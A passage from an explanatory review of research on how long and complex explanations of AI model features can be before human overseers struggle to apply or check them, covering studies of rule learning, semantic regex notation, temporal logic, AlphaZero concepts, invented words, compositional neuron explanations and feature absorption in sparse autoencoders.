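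The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, and people missed a mistake by the model itself, which is different from failing to notice that an explanation is wrong. But an overseer also has to look at both the text and the explanation, and could be so busy matching them that they overlook something odd in the text. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, or asking them for their own judgement before they see the model's. Both might be worth trying with feature explanations.

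### When an explanation makes people worse

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) looked for the point at which an explanation stops helping. Participants played noughts and crosses disguised as a different game, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew. The board has nine territories on three islands, each territory marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories needed to win and the third is still free.

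A machine-learning program worked out how the first player can win:

- To win in one move, take the territory that completes a set of three.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that after your opponent's reply you have no pairs but can win in two.

The last rule contains the one before it, so a reader has to keep track of both players over several moves.

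The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online who had scored near the average on a first test. They all practised on nine positions and saw the correct moves. Half of them also saw explanations of the rules in words and pictures, but they did not have these explanations during the final test.

People who had seen the explanations did better than those who hadn't on positions that could be won in two moves. There was no reliable difference on one-move wins, and the explanations made people worse on three-move wins.

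Ai and colleagues call the range in which an explanation helps a "cognitive window", and they define it by two conditions. The first is that people must be able to take the rule in. Their theory treats a learner as someone searching through possible rules, and the number of possibilities is

B = m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

where n is the number of clauses in the rule, m the number of templates for a clause, p the number of basic ideas available, and j the most conditions a clause can have. In the game, m is 4, p is 2 (making a move and counting pairs) and j is 2, so each clause multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 possible rules, and four allow about a million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out in full, which allows about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues put the limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for a group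 of students.

The second condition is that using the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move fails this condition, because anyone who knows how the game is won can already find the move. A feature explanation could fail it too, if consulting a long definition of "sarcastic" took more effort than judging whether a sentence is sarcastic without it.

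The evidence for the window is weak. Ai and colleagues based the limits of two and four clauses on what participants in the same experiments managed to write about their strategies, so the theory didn't predict them. The main analysis included only nine students and found no significant effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect either.

People may retain little of an explanation, judging by what participants wrote. Online participants who had seen the explanations gave 37 descriptions of their two-move strategies, and only two stated the conditions clearly and in the right order. Nobody did so for three moves. Ai and colleagues think the harm came from learning only part of the rule. For example, someone who remembers only "make exactly one pair" will often choose a bad move with confidence.

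An overseer who has the explanation on screen can reread it, so this kind of harm should be less likely. But it could still occur if the overseer goes through hundreds of texts and starts relying on memory.

### From errors to time

Some difficulties from the learning experiments, such as the difficulty of "or", seem to disappear when people are told the rule. In pilot studies for the alien experiments, Lage and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of "and" and "or", although the number of lines and the length of the "then" parts did affect response time. This makes sense because a reader who already knows the alternatives doesn't need to look for what the members share.

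When readers have enough time, a longer rule mainly slows them down. When the pilot studies imposed a time limit, accuracy was much lower, because people guessed rather than risk giving no answer. Overseers may face the same pressure. If every explanation for an SAE with 16,384 features contained one more concept that took six seconds to apply, checking a single text for each feature would take an extra 27 hours. An overseer who had to finish in a day would need to skip some features or start guessing, and would then make more errors.

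People can make errors with rules whose parts depend on one another even when they can see the whole rule, as they did in the experiment on statistical interactions. Muggleton and colleagues also describe a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and others that compared decision sets with decision lists. In a decision list, each rule applies only if none of the rules above it does. People answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately, and they were three times as accurate with the sets when describing in their own words what belonged to a class. An explanation with exceptions to its exceptions would be more like a decision list, since the reader can't apply any line without considering the others.

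The objection also fails when the overseer's job is to check the explanation. If the explanation leaves out an alternative, the overseer has to discover it from examples, as the participants in the learning experiments did, so "or" is hard again. The overseer may even find this harder than the participants did, because the overseer starts with a rule that seems to work.

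## Can new words or a stricter notation raise the limit?

If a long explanation slows readers down, a writer can name the parts that recur or replace English with a notation in which every symbol has a fixed meaning. Either way, readers have to learn the names or the notation before the explanation gets any easier. Narayanan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because a new concept can shorten an explanation but is also one more idea to process.

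### When a definition pays for itself

Suppose several features are active on the words "mother", "father", "sister" and "brother", each under different conditions. Each explanation could list all four words, or someone could define "kin word" once and use that name in every explanation. In the table, each literal and each use of the name counts as one symbol. The last column also includes the five symbols in the definition, one for the name and four for the words it covers.

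| Rule | Written out | With the name | Total so far, written out | Total so far, with the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin words in legal texts | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Kin words without a capital letter | 5 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Kin words in questions | 5 | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| Kin words in questions, except in legal texts | 6 | 3 | 21 | 14 |

For a single rule, the definition makes the explanation longer. It saves one symbol by the second rule and seven by the fourth. In general, a name that stands for d literals and appears n times saves

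(n − 1)(d − 1) − 2

symbols. A name for only two literals has to appear four times before it saves anything.

This calculation assumes that readers learn a definition by reading it once. If a reader has to read the definition of "kin word" ten times to learn it, that takes 50 symbols of reading instead of five, and the name has to be used in 17 rules to save that much reading. Ordinary English words add the least reading when used as names, because readers already know them.

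New words can't help much when a feature's exceptions have nothing in common. If someone invented a word for everything that activates the imaginary "starts with S" feature with 50 exceptions, only one explanation would use it, and readers would still have to learn all 51 literals to understand the word.

Programmers face the same choice when deciding whether to split a long calculation into named steps. Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, showed 113 programmers six short mathematical functions and asked them to work out what each did. Each function had three versions. One was a single long expression. The other two split it into steps and named the results, one with meaningless names such as "tmp1" and the other with meaningful names such as "mean".

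Splitting with meaningful names made a significant difference only for the function people found hardest, which checks whether a triangle has a right angle. For two others, the meaningless names seemed to make understanding slightly worse. So names may help mainly when a rule is hard and the reader already knows what the names mean. However, the programmers had to work out what the code did, while an overseer is told the rule.

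### A notation for features

Angie Boggust and colleagues designed a notation for feature explanations, which they present in *Semantic Regexes*. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that programmers use to search text for particular sequences of characters. A semantic regex can also describe meanings. To design the notation, the researchers looked through thousands of features by hand, and they kept adding elements until they could describe every feature they examined. They ended up with three basic elements, which they call primitives:

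| Primitive | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
| Lexeme | Any grammatical form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category of meaning | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |

Modifiers combine the primitives or restrict them. A context limits where a pattern applies, so the field "color" in the context "politics" matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies". Two elements written side by side must appear in that order, and a vertical bar between them means "or". A question mark makes an element optional. For example, the symbol "a" followed by an optional colour and a flower matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

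The notation has no element that means "not", so it can't directly express "starts with S, except 'short'", even though people have little trouble with a single exception. A writer would have to put the exception into the name of a field, in ordinary English.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe 100 features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using the notation and two standard methods that produce English. The median description was 41 characters long in the notation, 55 with the English method that shows GPT-4o-mini five examples and a number for each token's activity, and 139 with the English method that shows it 20 examples with the active words marked. One of the longer English descriptions begins "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference". The full description of the same feature in the notation is `[:symbol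 54:]`.

A shorter description is only an improvement if it is about as accurate as the longer one. Boggust and colleagues conclude that the notation matches English, but their detailed results are more mixed. Texts that another copy of GPT-4o-mini wrote from the notation activated the feature about as well as texts it wrote from the longer English descriptions. But the model was somewhat worse at recognising texts that activate the feature when it used the notation. For GPT-2 features, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on texts that activate the feature and texts that don't) was 0.81 with the notation and 0.86 with the longer English descriptions. The gaps for Gemma were slightly larger.

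Some of the extra English words may therefore have carried useful information. But GPT-4o-mini, the scorer, had learned the notation from a brief description and a few examples and sometimes misread it, so its errors may explain part of the gap.

The notation also gave more consistent descriptions. When the explainer was given different examples of the same feature, it produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time in the notation, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two English methods. That should make it easier for an overseer to spot two features that do the same thing.

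A stricter notation doesn't stop explanations from growing. In a larger sample of 1,000 features per layer, the average number of components (symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts) rose from early to later layers. Single-primitive descriptions became less common, and fields, the most abstract primitive, became more common. If the features that matter most for oversight are in later layers, as seems likely for something as abstract as deception, their explanations will tend to be among the longest. The notation also often produced incoherent descriptions of strongly polysemantic features.

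### What 24 experts did with it

Boggust and colleagues also tested the notation on people, in one of the few experiments to give human readers explanations of real features. The participants were 24 AI experts from the researchers' own organisation. Each of them read six descriptions of GPT-2 features, three in English and three in the notation. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss. These are two of the four tests of understanding, and the researchers scored the answers against the feature itself:

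score = highest activity on the three phrases − activity on the near miss

A high score means the participant knew roughly where the feature's boundary was. Participants did as well or better with the notation on 9 of the 12 features.

The English descriptions often contained extra details that misled people. For example, one feature was active on forms of the phrase "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. A participant took this as a requirement and wrote a sentence about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means, intending it as a near miss. The sentence strongly activated the feature because the phrase alone was enough.

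Another feature was active on times followed by "p.m.", which the notation expresses as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. Everyone who saw the notation included "p.m." in their phrases. The English version contained the words "hours in the 'p.m.' format", and one reader took this to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.

English did substantially better on two features, because the notation was accurate but too brief. One feature was active on days of the week within full sentences. Many people who read the notation `[:field days of the week:]` wrote only "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases, which activated it more.

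The extra words in "indicating specific events" look just like the ones that misled the reader of "expected to". In an English description, readers can't tell which details are conditions and which are commentary. In the notation, every detail is a condition, but some real conditions may be missing. The researchers give another example, a feature that is active on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift. The description `[:field musician:]` wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would activate the feature too.

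The experiment was small, with about six readers for each of the 24 descriptions (two per feature). If the two formats were equally good and ties were impossible, the notation would still do better on at least 9 of the 12 features about 7% of the time. The nine also include any ties, which makes the evidence weaker still. The researchers say they wanted qualitative insight and weren't trying to measure reliability.

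They also chose features with accurate descriptions in both formats. They kept only features on which both descriptions scored above 75% in an automated test, then picked 12 and checked the descriptions by hand. This was a sensible way to compare formats, but it means we can't learn from the experiment how people cope with features that are hard to describe, or whether they notice when a description is wrong.

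After a short introduction to the notation and one example, most participants interpreted it correctly. The researchers received more questions about the English descriptions than about the notation.

### Exact rules can still be hard to check

Other notations have done much worse with human readers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at particular times. Engineers use formulas of this kind to specify what a robot may do, and often assume that people can interpret them. The researchers checked 25 papers that claimed people could and found none that had tested the claim on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

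In one experiment, 62 people judged rules for a team playing capture the flag. For each rule, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, whether it allowed a losing plan, or whether no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Participants saw some of the rules as formulas, others as indented English and the rest as decision trees. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did the number of symbols in the rule, which ranged from 17 to 49. People who were familiar with formal methods did better, but they also tended to be overconfident.

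The most worrying errors were on rules that allowed the team to lose. Participants got these wrong more often than right but mostly got the valid rules right, so they seem to have tended to approve whatever they saw. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

To write a phrase containing "p.m.", a reader has to think of only one case that fits the description, but to approve a rule for the game, a reader has to consider every plan that fits it, including ones that nobody intended. An overseer deciding whether an explanation allows dangerous behaviour has a task more like the second. If so, a stricter notation may help people apply an explanation without making them much better at finding what is wrong with it.

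### Teaching chess concepts without names

Some machine concepts may not correspond to any combination of existing words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the program that people didn't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

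They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity, much like a feature. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for the sparsest direction v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. A plan can also work by keeping something from happening, and in that case they reversed the inequality.

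"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" eliminated 97.6% of its candidate chess concepts because they couldn't be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. It then dropped 27.1% of the rest because they didn't seem new compared with human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. They first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. Next, they studied the same puzzles along with the moves AlphaZero would play. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description for any of the concepts.

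| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

The study had no control group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general without learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier for some concepts, which matters more because each set had only four puzzles.

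If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without an explanation that anyone could write down. One concept covers both a position where White gives up the queen for two less valuable pieces and a long-term advantage, and a position where a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 to 2 correct answers out of 4, but the researchers say it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. A player in this situation can recognise new cases, which is one of the four tests, but may not be able to say where the concept stops applying.

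Teaching by example is also slow. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, about 12 for each concept, and was expected to spend considerable time on them. At that rate, learning every feature of a 16,384-feature SAE would take nearly 200,000 examples. Teaching by example might be worth doing for a few important features.

### A vocabulary shared with the model

Been Kim, who co-wrote the chess study, and two colleagues propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that people and models should share new words for such concepts. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so a familiar word can mislead. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume that the unit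 tracks exactly what they mean by sentiment, while a new word would remind them that it might not.

This could help overseers notice when an explanation is wrong, because they would have fewer expectations to overcome. But those expectations also make familiar words easier to understand. Readers can roughly guess what "sentiment" means at once, but someone has to teach them an invented word first.

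Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary words may be enough to describe any concept at length, but they think such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. People would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to describe one every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is the same argument as the calculation for "kin word", and it works only for concepts that come up often. The researchers accept this, since they expect a new word to survive only if it is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

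They also accept that naming a concept doesn't make anyone understand it. The learner has to be able to grasp the concept, which is why the chess study used grandmasters.

In their experiments, they taught new words to models, not to people. They added a word to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. In one test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found the right number. With a new word trained to mean something like "different from before", its guesses varied much more.

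In another test, they tried to learn from the model by training a new word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. When they used the word to ask for extremely "good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The difference is modest, and a person would still have to read the answers to work out what the word means.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, then asked the model what each word meant. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples, and the model's long descriptions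 closed 83%.

Single-word synonyms did much worse, and some were very odd. For a word that meant "in one sentence", Gemma offered the synonym "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from Gemini, a different Google model, though people would not guess that "lack" means "brief".

A person and a model could therefore each use the same word consistently but in different ways. Testing the word on the model alone wouldn't reveal this. If overseers are to rely on a new word, someone also has to check that people who have learned it can predict how the model will use it, including in cases that almost fit the word.

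Models also have trouble with words they haven't learned. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and others in which replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance. Newer models may handle new words better, but a pipeline that uses invented terms would need to teach those terms to the explainer and the scorer as well as the overseer.

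### Why names slowed readers down

In Lage and colleagues' experiments on aliens' meals and medicines, people answered more slowly when the concepts had names. This seems to be evidence against introducing new words, but each name appeared only twice in the rules. If a name stands for two conditions, as "windy" does, defining it and using it twice takes one more symbol than writing the conditions out both times. Each question was also about a different alien, to keep people from carrying over what they had learned.

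The names may have made things worse. "Windy" already has a meaning unrelated to news or coughing. The programmers did best with names like "mean", which they already knew and which fitted the calculation. Similarly, readers of semantic regexes had only a few new elements to learn, and the words inside the brackets were ordinary English.

The results are compatible if a name slows people down while they are learning it and speeds them up later. An experiment could test this by having one group of readers use the same ten invented terms for several weeks while a second group sees every term written out. The first group should start slower and end up faster, and the point where it overtakes the second would show how many times a term must be used before it helps. The test should include examples that almost fit a term but don't, since a familiar name could make people faster but also more careless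 about what the term excludes.

However, the readers given names might never catch up. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might fix this. In that case layout would matter more than practice, and software that shows the definition when the reader points at a name might help more than weeks of training. Until someone has tested this, a term that would appear in only one or two explanations is probably better written out in full.

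## How long must an explanation be to match what a feature does?

Writing explanations out in full is practical only if accurate ones are reasonably short. To find out how long they need to be, researchers can have a computer search for the most accurate explanation of each length and measure how much each extra term improves accuracy. Mu and Andreas (2020) did this in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, using logical formulas to explain single neurons in image and text networks.

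### Fitting a formula to a neuron

Their main network recognises scenes in photographs. They used photographs that came with labels for 1,105 concepts, such as "water", "blue" and "tennis court", showing which pixels belong to each. The method has three steps:

1. Turn the neuron's activity into a yes-or-no map. The 0.5% of pixels with the highest activity across all the photographs count as active, and the rest as inactive.
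2. Score each concept by how well its pixels overlap with the active ones, and keep the ten best.
3. Extend each of the ten with another concept, using "and", "or" or "and not". Score the new formulas, keep the ten best, and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both fit the formula and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. If H is the number of hits and E is the number of errors, as in F1, then IoU equals H / (H + E).

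In a made-up example, a neuron is active on 100 pixels. "Water" covers 80 pixels, of which 40 are active, so its score is 40 / (100 + 80 − 40), or 0.29. "River" covers another 30 pixels, of which 20 are active. The formula "water or river" therefore covers 110 pixels, of which 60 are active, and its score is 60 / (100 + 110 − 60), or 0.40.

If an "or" adds an alternative with *a* new hits and *b* new false alarms, the score goes from H / (H + E) to (H + *a*) / (H + E + *b*). This is an improvement only when *a*/*b* is greater than the old score, so a low score is easy to raise. At a score of 0.05, an alternative with 19 false alarms for every hit still raises it. A search that maximises this score will therefore tend to collect alternatives, including some that would mislead a reader.

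The average score was 0.059 with one concept per neuron and 0.099 with up to ten, a rise of 68%. Longer formulas added little. A score of 0.059 means about 16 wrong pixels for every right one, and 0.099 still means about nine. Mu and Andreas suggest that some of the unexplained behaviour is noise and some involves concepts that the photographs had no labels for.

Raising the limit from one concept to ten increased the score of one neuron's explanation from 0.05 to 0.17. The one-concept explanation was "bullring". The longer one listed eight sports grounds, including baseball fields and tennis courts, plus "and not football field" and "and not railing". A person could shorten this to "sports grounds, except football fields" and lose little.

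Most of the formulas don't shorten so easily. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged 40 polysemantic. For another 28, the pictures had something in common that the words didn't show. One neuron detects vertical rails, for which there was no label, and its formula is "cradle or bus or fire escape". Someone with only the formula would be unlikely to guess rails. So in more than half the neurons, the alternatives had no obvious connection in words, and people found this kind of "or" harder to learn.

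In the text network, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were still rising at lengths above 30. The networks are small and old, and single neurons are harder to explain than SAE features. But the results suggest there may be no natural length at which an explanation is complete.

### Searching every formula

The search keeps only ten formulas at each step, so it can discard the beginning of a better one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) present an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula. For each unfinished formula, it calculates the highest and lowest scores that adding more concepts could produce. It then drops any formula whose highest possible score is below the lowest score that another is sure to reach. In the hardest setting, this took about an hour and a half per neuron, while they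 estimate that checking every formula would take hundreds of millions of hours.

When a pixel could count as more than one concept, such as both "table" and "white", the older search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in a second and 39% in a third. But for the neurons where the two searches disagreed, the newer one raised the average score only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the first network, and by even less in the others. Poor searching is therefore not the main reason short formulas fit badly.

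La Rosa and Gilpin note that the best possible score would approach 1 if formulas could be any length. They limit formulas, typically to three concepts, because long explanations "would not aid user understanding". They assume this and don't test it on readers.

They also found formulas that fit equally well but would lead a reader to different conclusions. One neuron's formula was "ball pit or flower, and not dining room", while the exact search gave "flower and not dining room, or ball pit". The two score the same because none of the photographs shows a ball pit in a dining room. A reader of the first formula would call such a photograph a near miss, although nobody has checked how the neuron responds to one.

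### Weak activity

All these formulas describe only a neuron's strongest activity. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much that leaves out. They switched off the neurons in an image network one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (its training error) changed on each picture. The 0.2% of pictures that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top half of pictures accounted for 77%.

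A feature can also respond weakly to things that differ from what activates it most. One neuron was most active on pictures of snow and skiing but responded weakly to dogs and similar animals. An overseer who had read the explanation "snow and skiing" would have no reason to expect the neuron to respond to dogs.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided a neuron's activity into ranges and found a formula for each. Five ranges with three concepts each make 15 concepts per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng think such explanations are getting hard to understand because the concepts "interact in complicated ways". The reader also has to compare five formulas, and a picture may fit more than one.

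### Weights instead of logic

Oikarinen and Weng propose adding concepts up instead of joining them with "and" and "or". The predicted activity on a picture x is

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that the picture contains concept c, and w is that concept's weight. Their method adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would raise the correlation with the neuron's real activity by less than 0.02. The average length ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 concepts, depending on the network and the source of the concept labels.

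In one network, explanations averaging 4.7 concepts predicted neurons' activity with a correlation of 0.38. This was twice the correlation of the best older method, but it accounts for only about 14% of the variance. When the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with the predictions, the result scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activity and 1 is perfect.

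They describe these explanations as easy to comprehend, but they tested them by having another model make the predictions. One randomly chosen neuron has the explanation

2.26 × birdhouse + 1.17 × slot machine + 1.12 × wind instrument + 0.90 × rodent

This makes it easy to see that birdhouses matter most, but it takes more work to say which pictures would push the sum above 2. A birdhouse is enough on its own, and so are any two of the other three. As a formula, that is "birdhouse, or at least two of slot machine, wind instrument and rodent", which has six literals. The second half has the same structure as "at least two of black, square and large", the rule that more than four in ten online participants failed to learn from examples.

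A weighted sum can be easier to read than the equivalent formula and still be hard to use. The apartment-price experiments tested readers on formulas with two and eight terms. In three of Oikarinen and Weng's five networks, the average explanation length falls between those two, and nobody has tested readers in that range.

### How sparse autoencoders create exceptions

SAEs should shorten explanations, because giving each concept its own feature would remove the need to list unrelated alternatives. But explanations of SAE features still tend to have more components in later layers. Absorption also gives features unintended exceptions. For example, a feature for "starts with S" can become one for "starts with S, except 'short'".

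Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, just as "short" occurs only in words that start with S, and changed nothing else. The SAE now learned "feature 0 and not feature 1" instead of feature 0. The "not feature 1" exception came entirely from the training method, since the simulated data contained the general feature 0.

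They measured how often this happens in real models by training a simple classifier to recognise first letters from the model's activity. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified tokens on which the general feature is inactive and a more specific one supplies the letter instead. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features per token. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also reports high absorption when few features are active.

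Chanin and colleagues found that the first-letter features of very sparse SAEs were inactive on many words they should have covered, while those of less sparse SAEs, which allow more active features per token, were active on many words they shouldn't have been. An accurate explanation would have to list more exceptions in the first case and more alternatives in the second. The cleanest features came from SAEs with roughly 25 to 50 active features per token in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones.

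In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a general feature is active when a more specific one is, using 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. In the sparsest SAEs, the probability was 0.41. It rose to 0.91 and then 0.99 as the number of active features per token grew, but the features in the least sparse SAEs were polysemantic.

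An explanation may need many exceptions to be accurate. In an SAE with about 4,000 features, the main S feature was inactive on 682 tokens starting with S. A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, so a single exception could cover nearly half. In other cases, the missing tokens were spread over many features for particular words or stems, which each accounted for about 1% of them and together accounted for 50% to 71%. This suggests that one letter can need 50 or more separate exceptions, so the imaginary "starts with S" feature with 50 exceptions is plausible.

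The evidence on dictionary size is less clear. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features and checked how well they recovered general and specific concepts from hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level, one of the two largest sizes recovered the concepts best. Some general features faded as the dictionary grew, then came back as it grew further. Chanin and colleagues had compared only two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000, so they may have seen only the fading. But Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers and may behave differently from Gemma.

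Pressure to use few features can also remove specific features altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this would happen for a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear. Suppose k members of the family are present at once, each active feature costs λ, and each member differs from the general concept "fruit" by an amount α. Separate features represent everything exactly and cost λk. A single "fruit" feature costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

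λ > α²k / (k − 1)

If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two members present and about 0.31 with five. In simulated data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted point in all 30 settings. SAEs trained on simulated data were close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

*HiPACE* also calls this absorption, but it has the opposite effect on explanations. "Fruit" is a short and accurate explanation, but the reader can't learn from the feature which fruit it was.

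### Choosing features by description length

If counting active features leads to bad exceptions, a different measure might lead to better features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that takes the fewest bits to transmit a model's activity to someone else, at a fixed level of accuracy. They call the result an MDL-SAE, after minimum description length. For each token, the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly, which takes at most about

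L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B the bits for each one's strength, and D the size of the dictionary. With 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits each, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in GPT-2's activity takes 5,376.

At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. This SAE would be as sparse as possible but useless as an explanation. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that it would take 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

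In a test on handwritten digits, the sparsest SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits from the training data, while the least sparse learned small fragments and dots. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

Description length also favours hierarchies, which sparsity penalises. Suppose half of all inputs concern animals, and half of those concern birds. An ordinary SAE would have one feature for "bird" and another for "animal, but not bird", and sending the two separately takes about 1.62 bits per input. Sending "animal" or "not animal" first, and then "bird" or "not bird" only for animals, takes an average of 1.5 bits. The shorter code also has the simpler explanation, since "animal" no longer needs an exception for birds.

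Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people be able to understand each feature separately, which they call independent additivity, because there are far too many combinations of features to keep in mind. Absorption seems to break this requirement, because a reader has to know about the "short" feature to understand why the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

### Bits and effort

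The bits in these calculations measure how much information it takes to send a feature's activity, not how hard the feature is to understand. For example, "black objects" and parity each cover four of Shepard's eight objects, so for either rule it takes one bit per object to say whether the rule holds. But people find "black objects" the easiest of the six types and parity the hardest.

The receiver in this scheme also has the SAE's decoder already and needs no verbal descriptions of the features. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone would still have to interpret the features and describe them in ordinary language. At ten words per description, explaining the 65 features active on a single token would take 650 words.

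Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take a wider view and ask what makes one explanation better than another. They draw on the philosophy of science for a list of virtues, and they separate three things that people mean by simplicity:

- **Parsimony** is the number of things the explanation refers to.
- **Conciseness** is the number of bits needed to state it.
- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

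An explanation's length can be measured by the number of things it refers to, the number of bits needed to write it out, or the length of the shortest program that prints it. These measures can disagree. A list of the 168 prime numbers below 1,000 refers to many things and takes many bits to write out, but a very short program can print it. None of them measures how long a person would need to learn or apply the list.

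Other virtues concern how well an explanation fits data it wasn't built from and whether it connects separate observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would improve this quantity:

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. The formula is meant to discourage patches that rescue a failing explanation, such as exceptions, but a true exception will still improve the total if there is enough data. Suppose that stating an exception takes 16 bits, as in the imaginary dictionary, and that the explanation gives each prediction a 1% chance of being wrong. Each time "short" appears and the feature is inactive, the explanation without the exception scores about 6.6 bits worse than the one with it. After three appearances the difference is about 20 bits,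 which is more than the 16 bits needed to state the exception, so adding it improves the total.

Most words appear far more than three times in the text that researchers use to study features, so by this standard an explanation should list nearly every real exception, however many there are. A limit on length has to come from how much a reader can understand, which neither this formula nor minimum description length takes into account.

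### Do features have atoms?

How long an explanation must be depends partly on whether the model's features match ideas people have words for. Peng and colleagues argue that language models build their representations from a fixed set of atomic features. They prove that if a sparse and sufficiently rich set of such features exists, any smaller dictionary that describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

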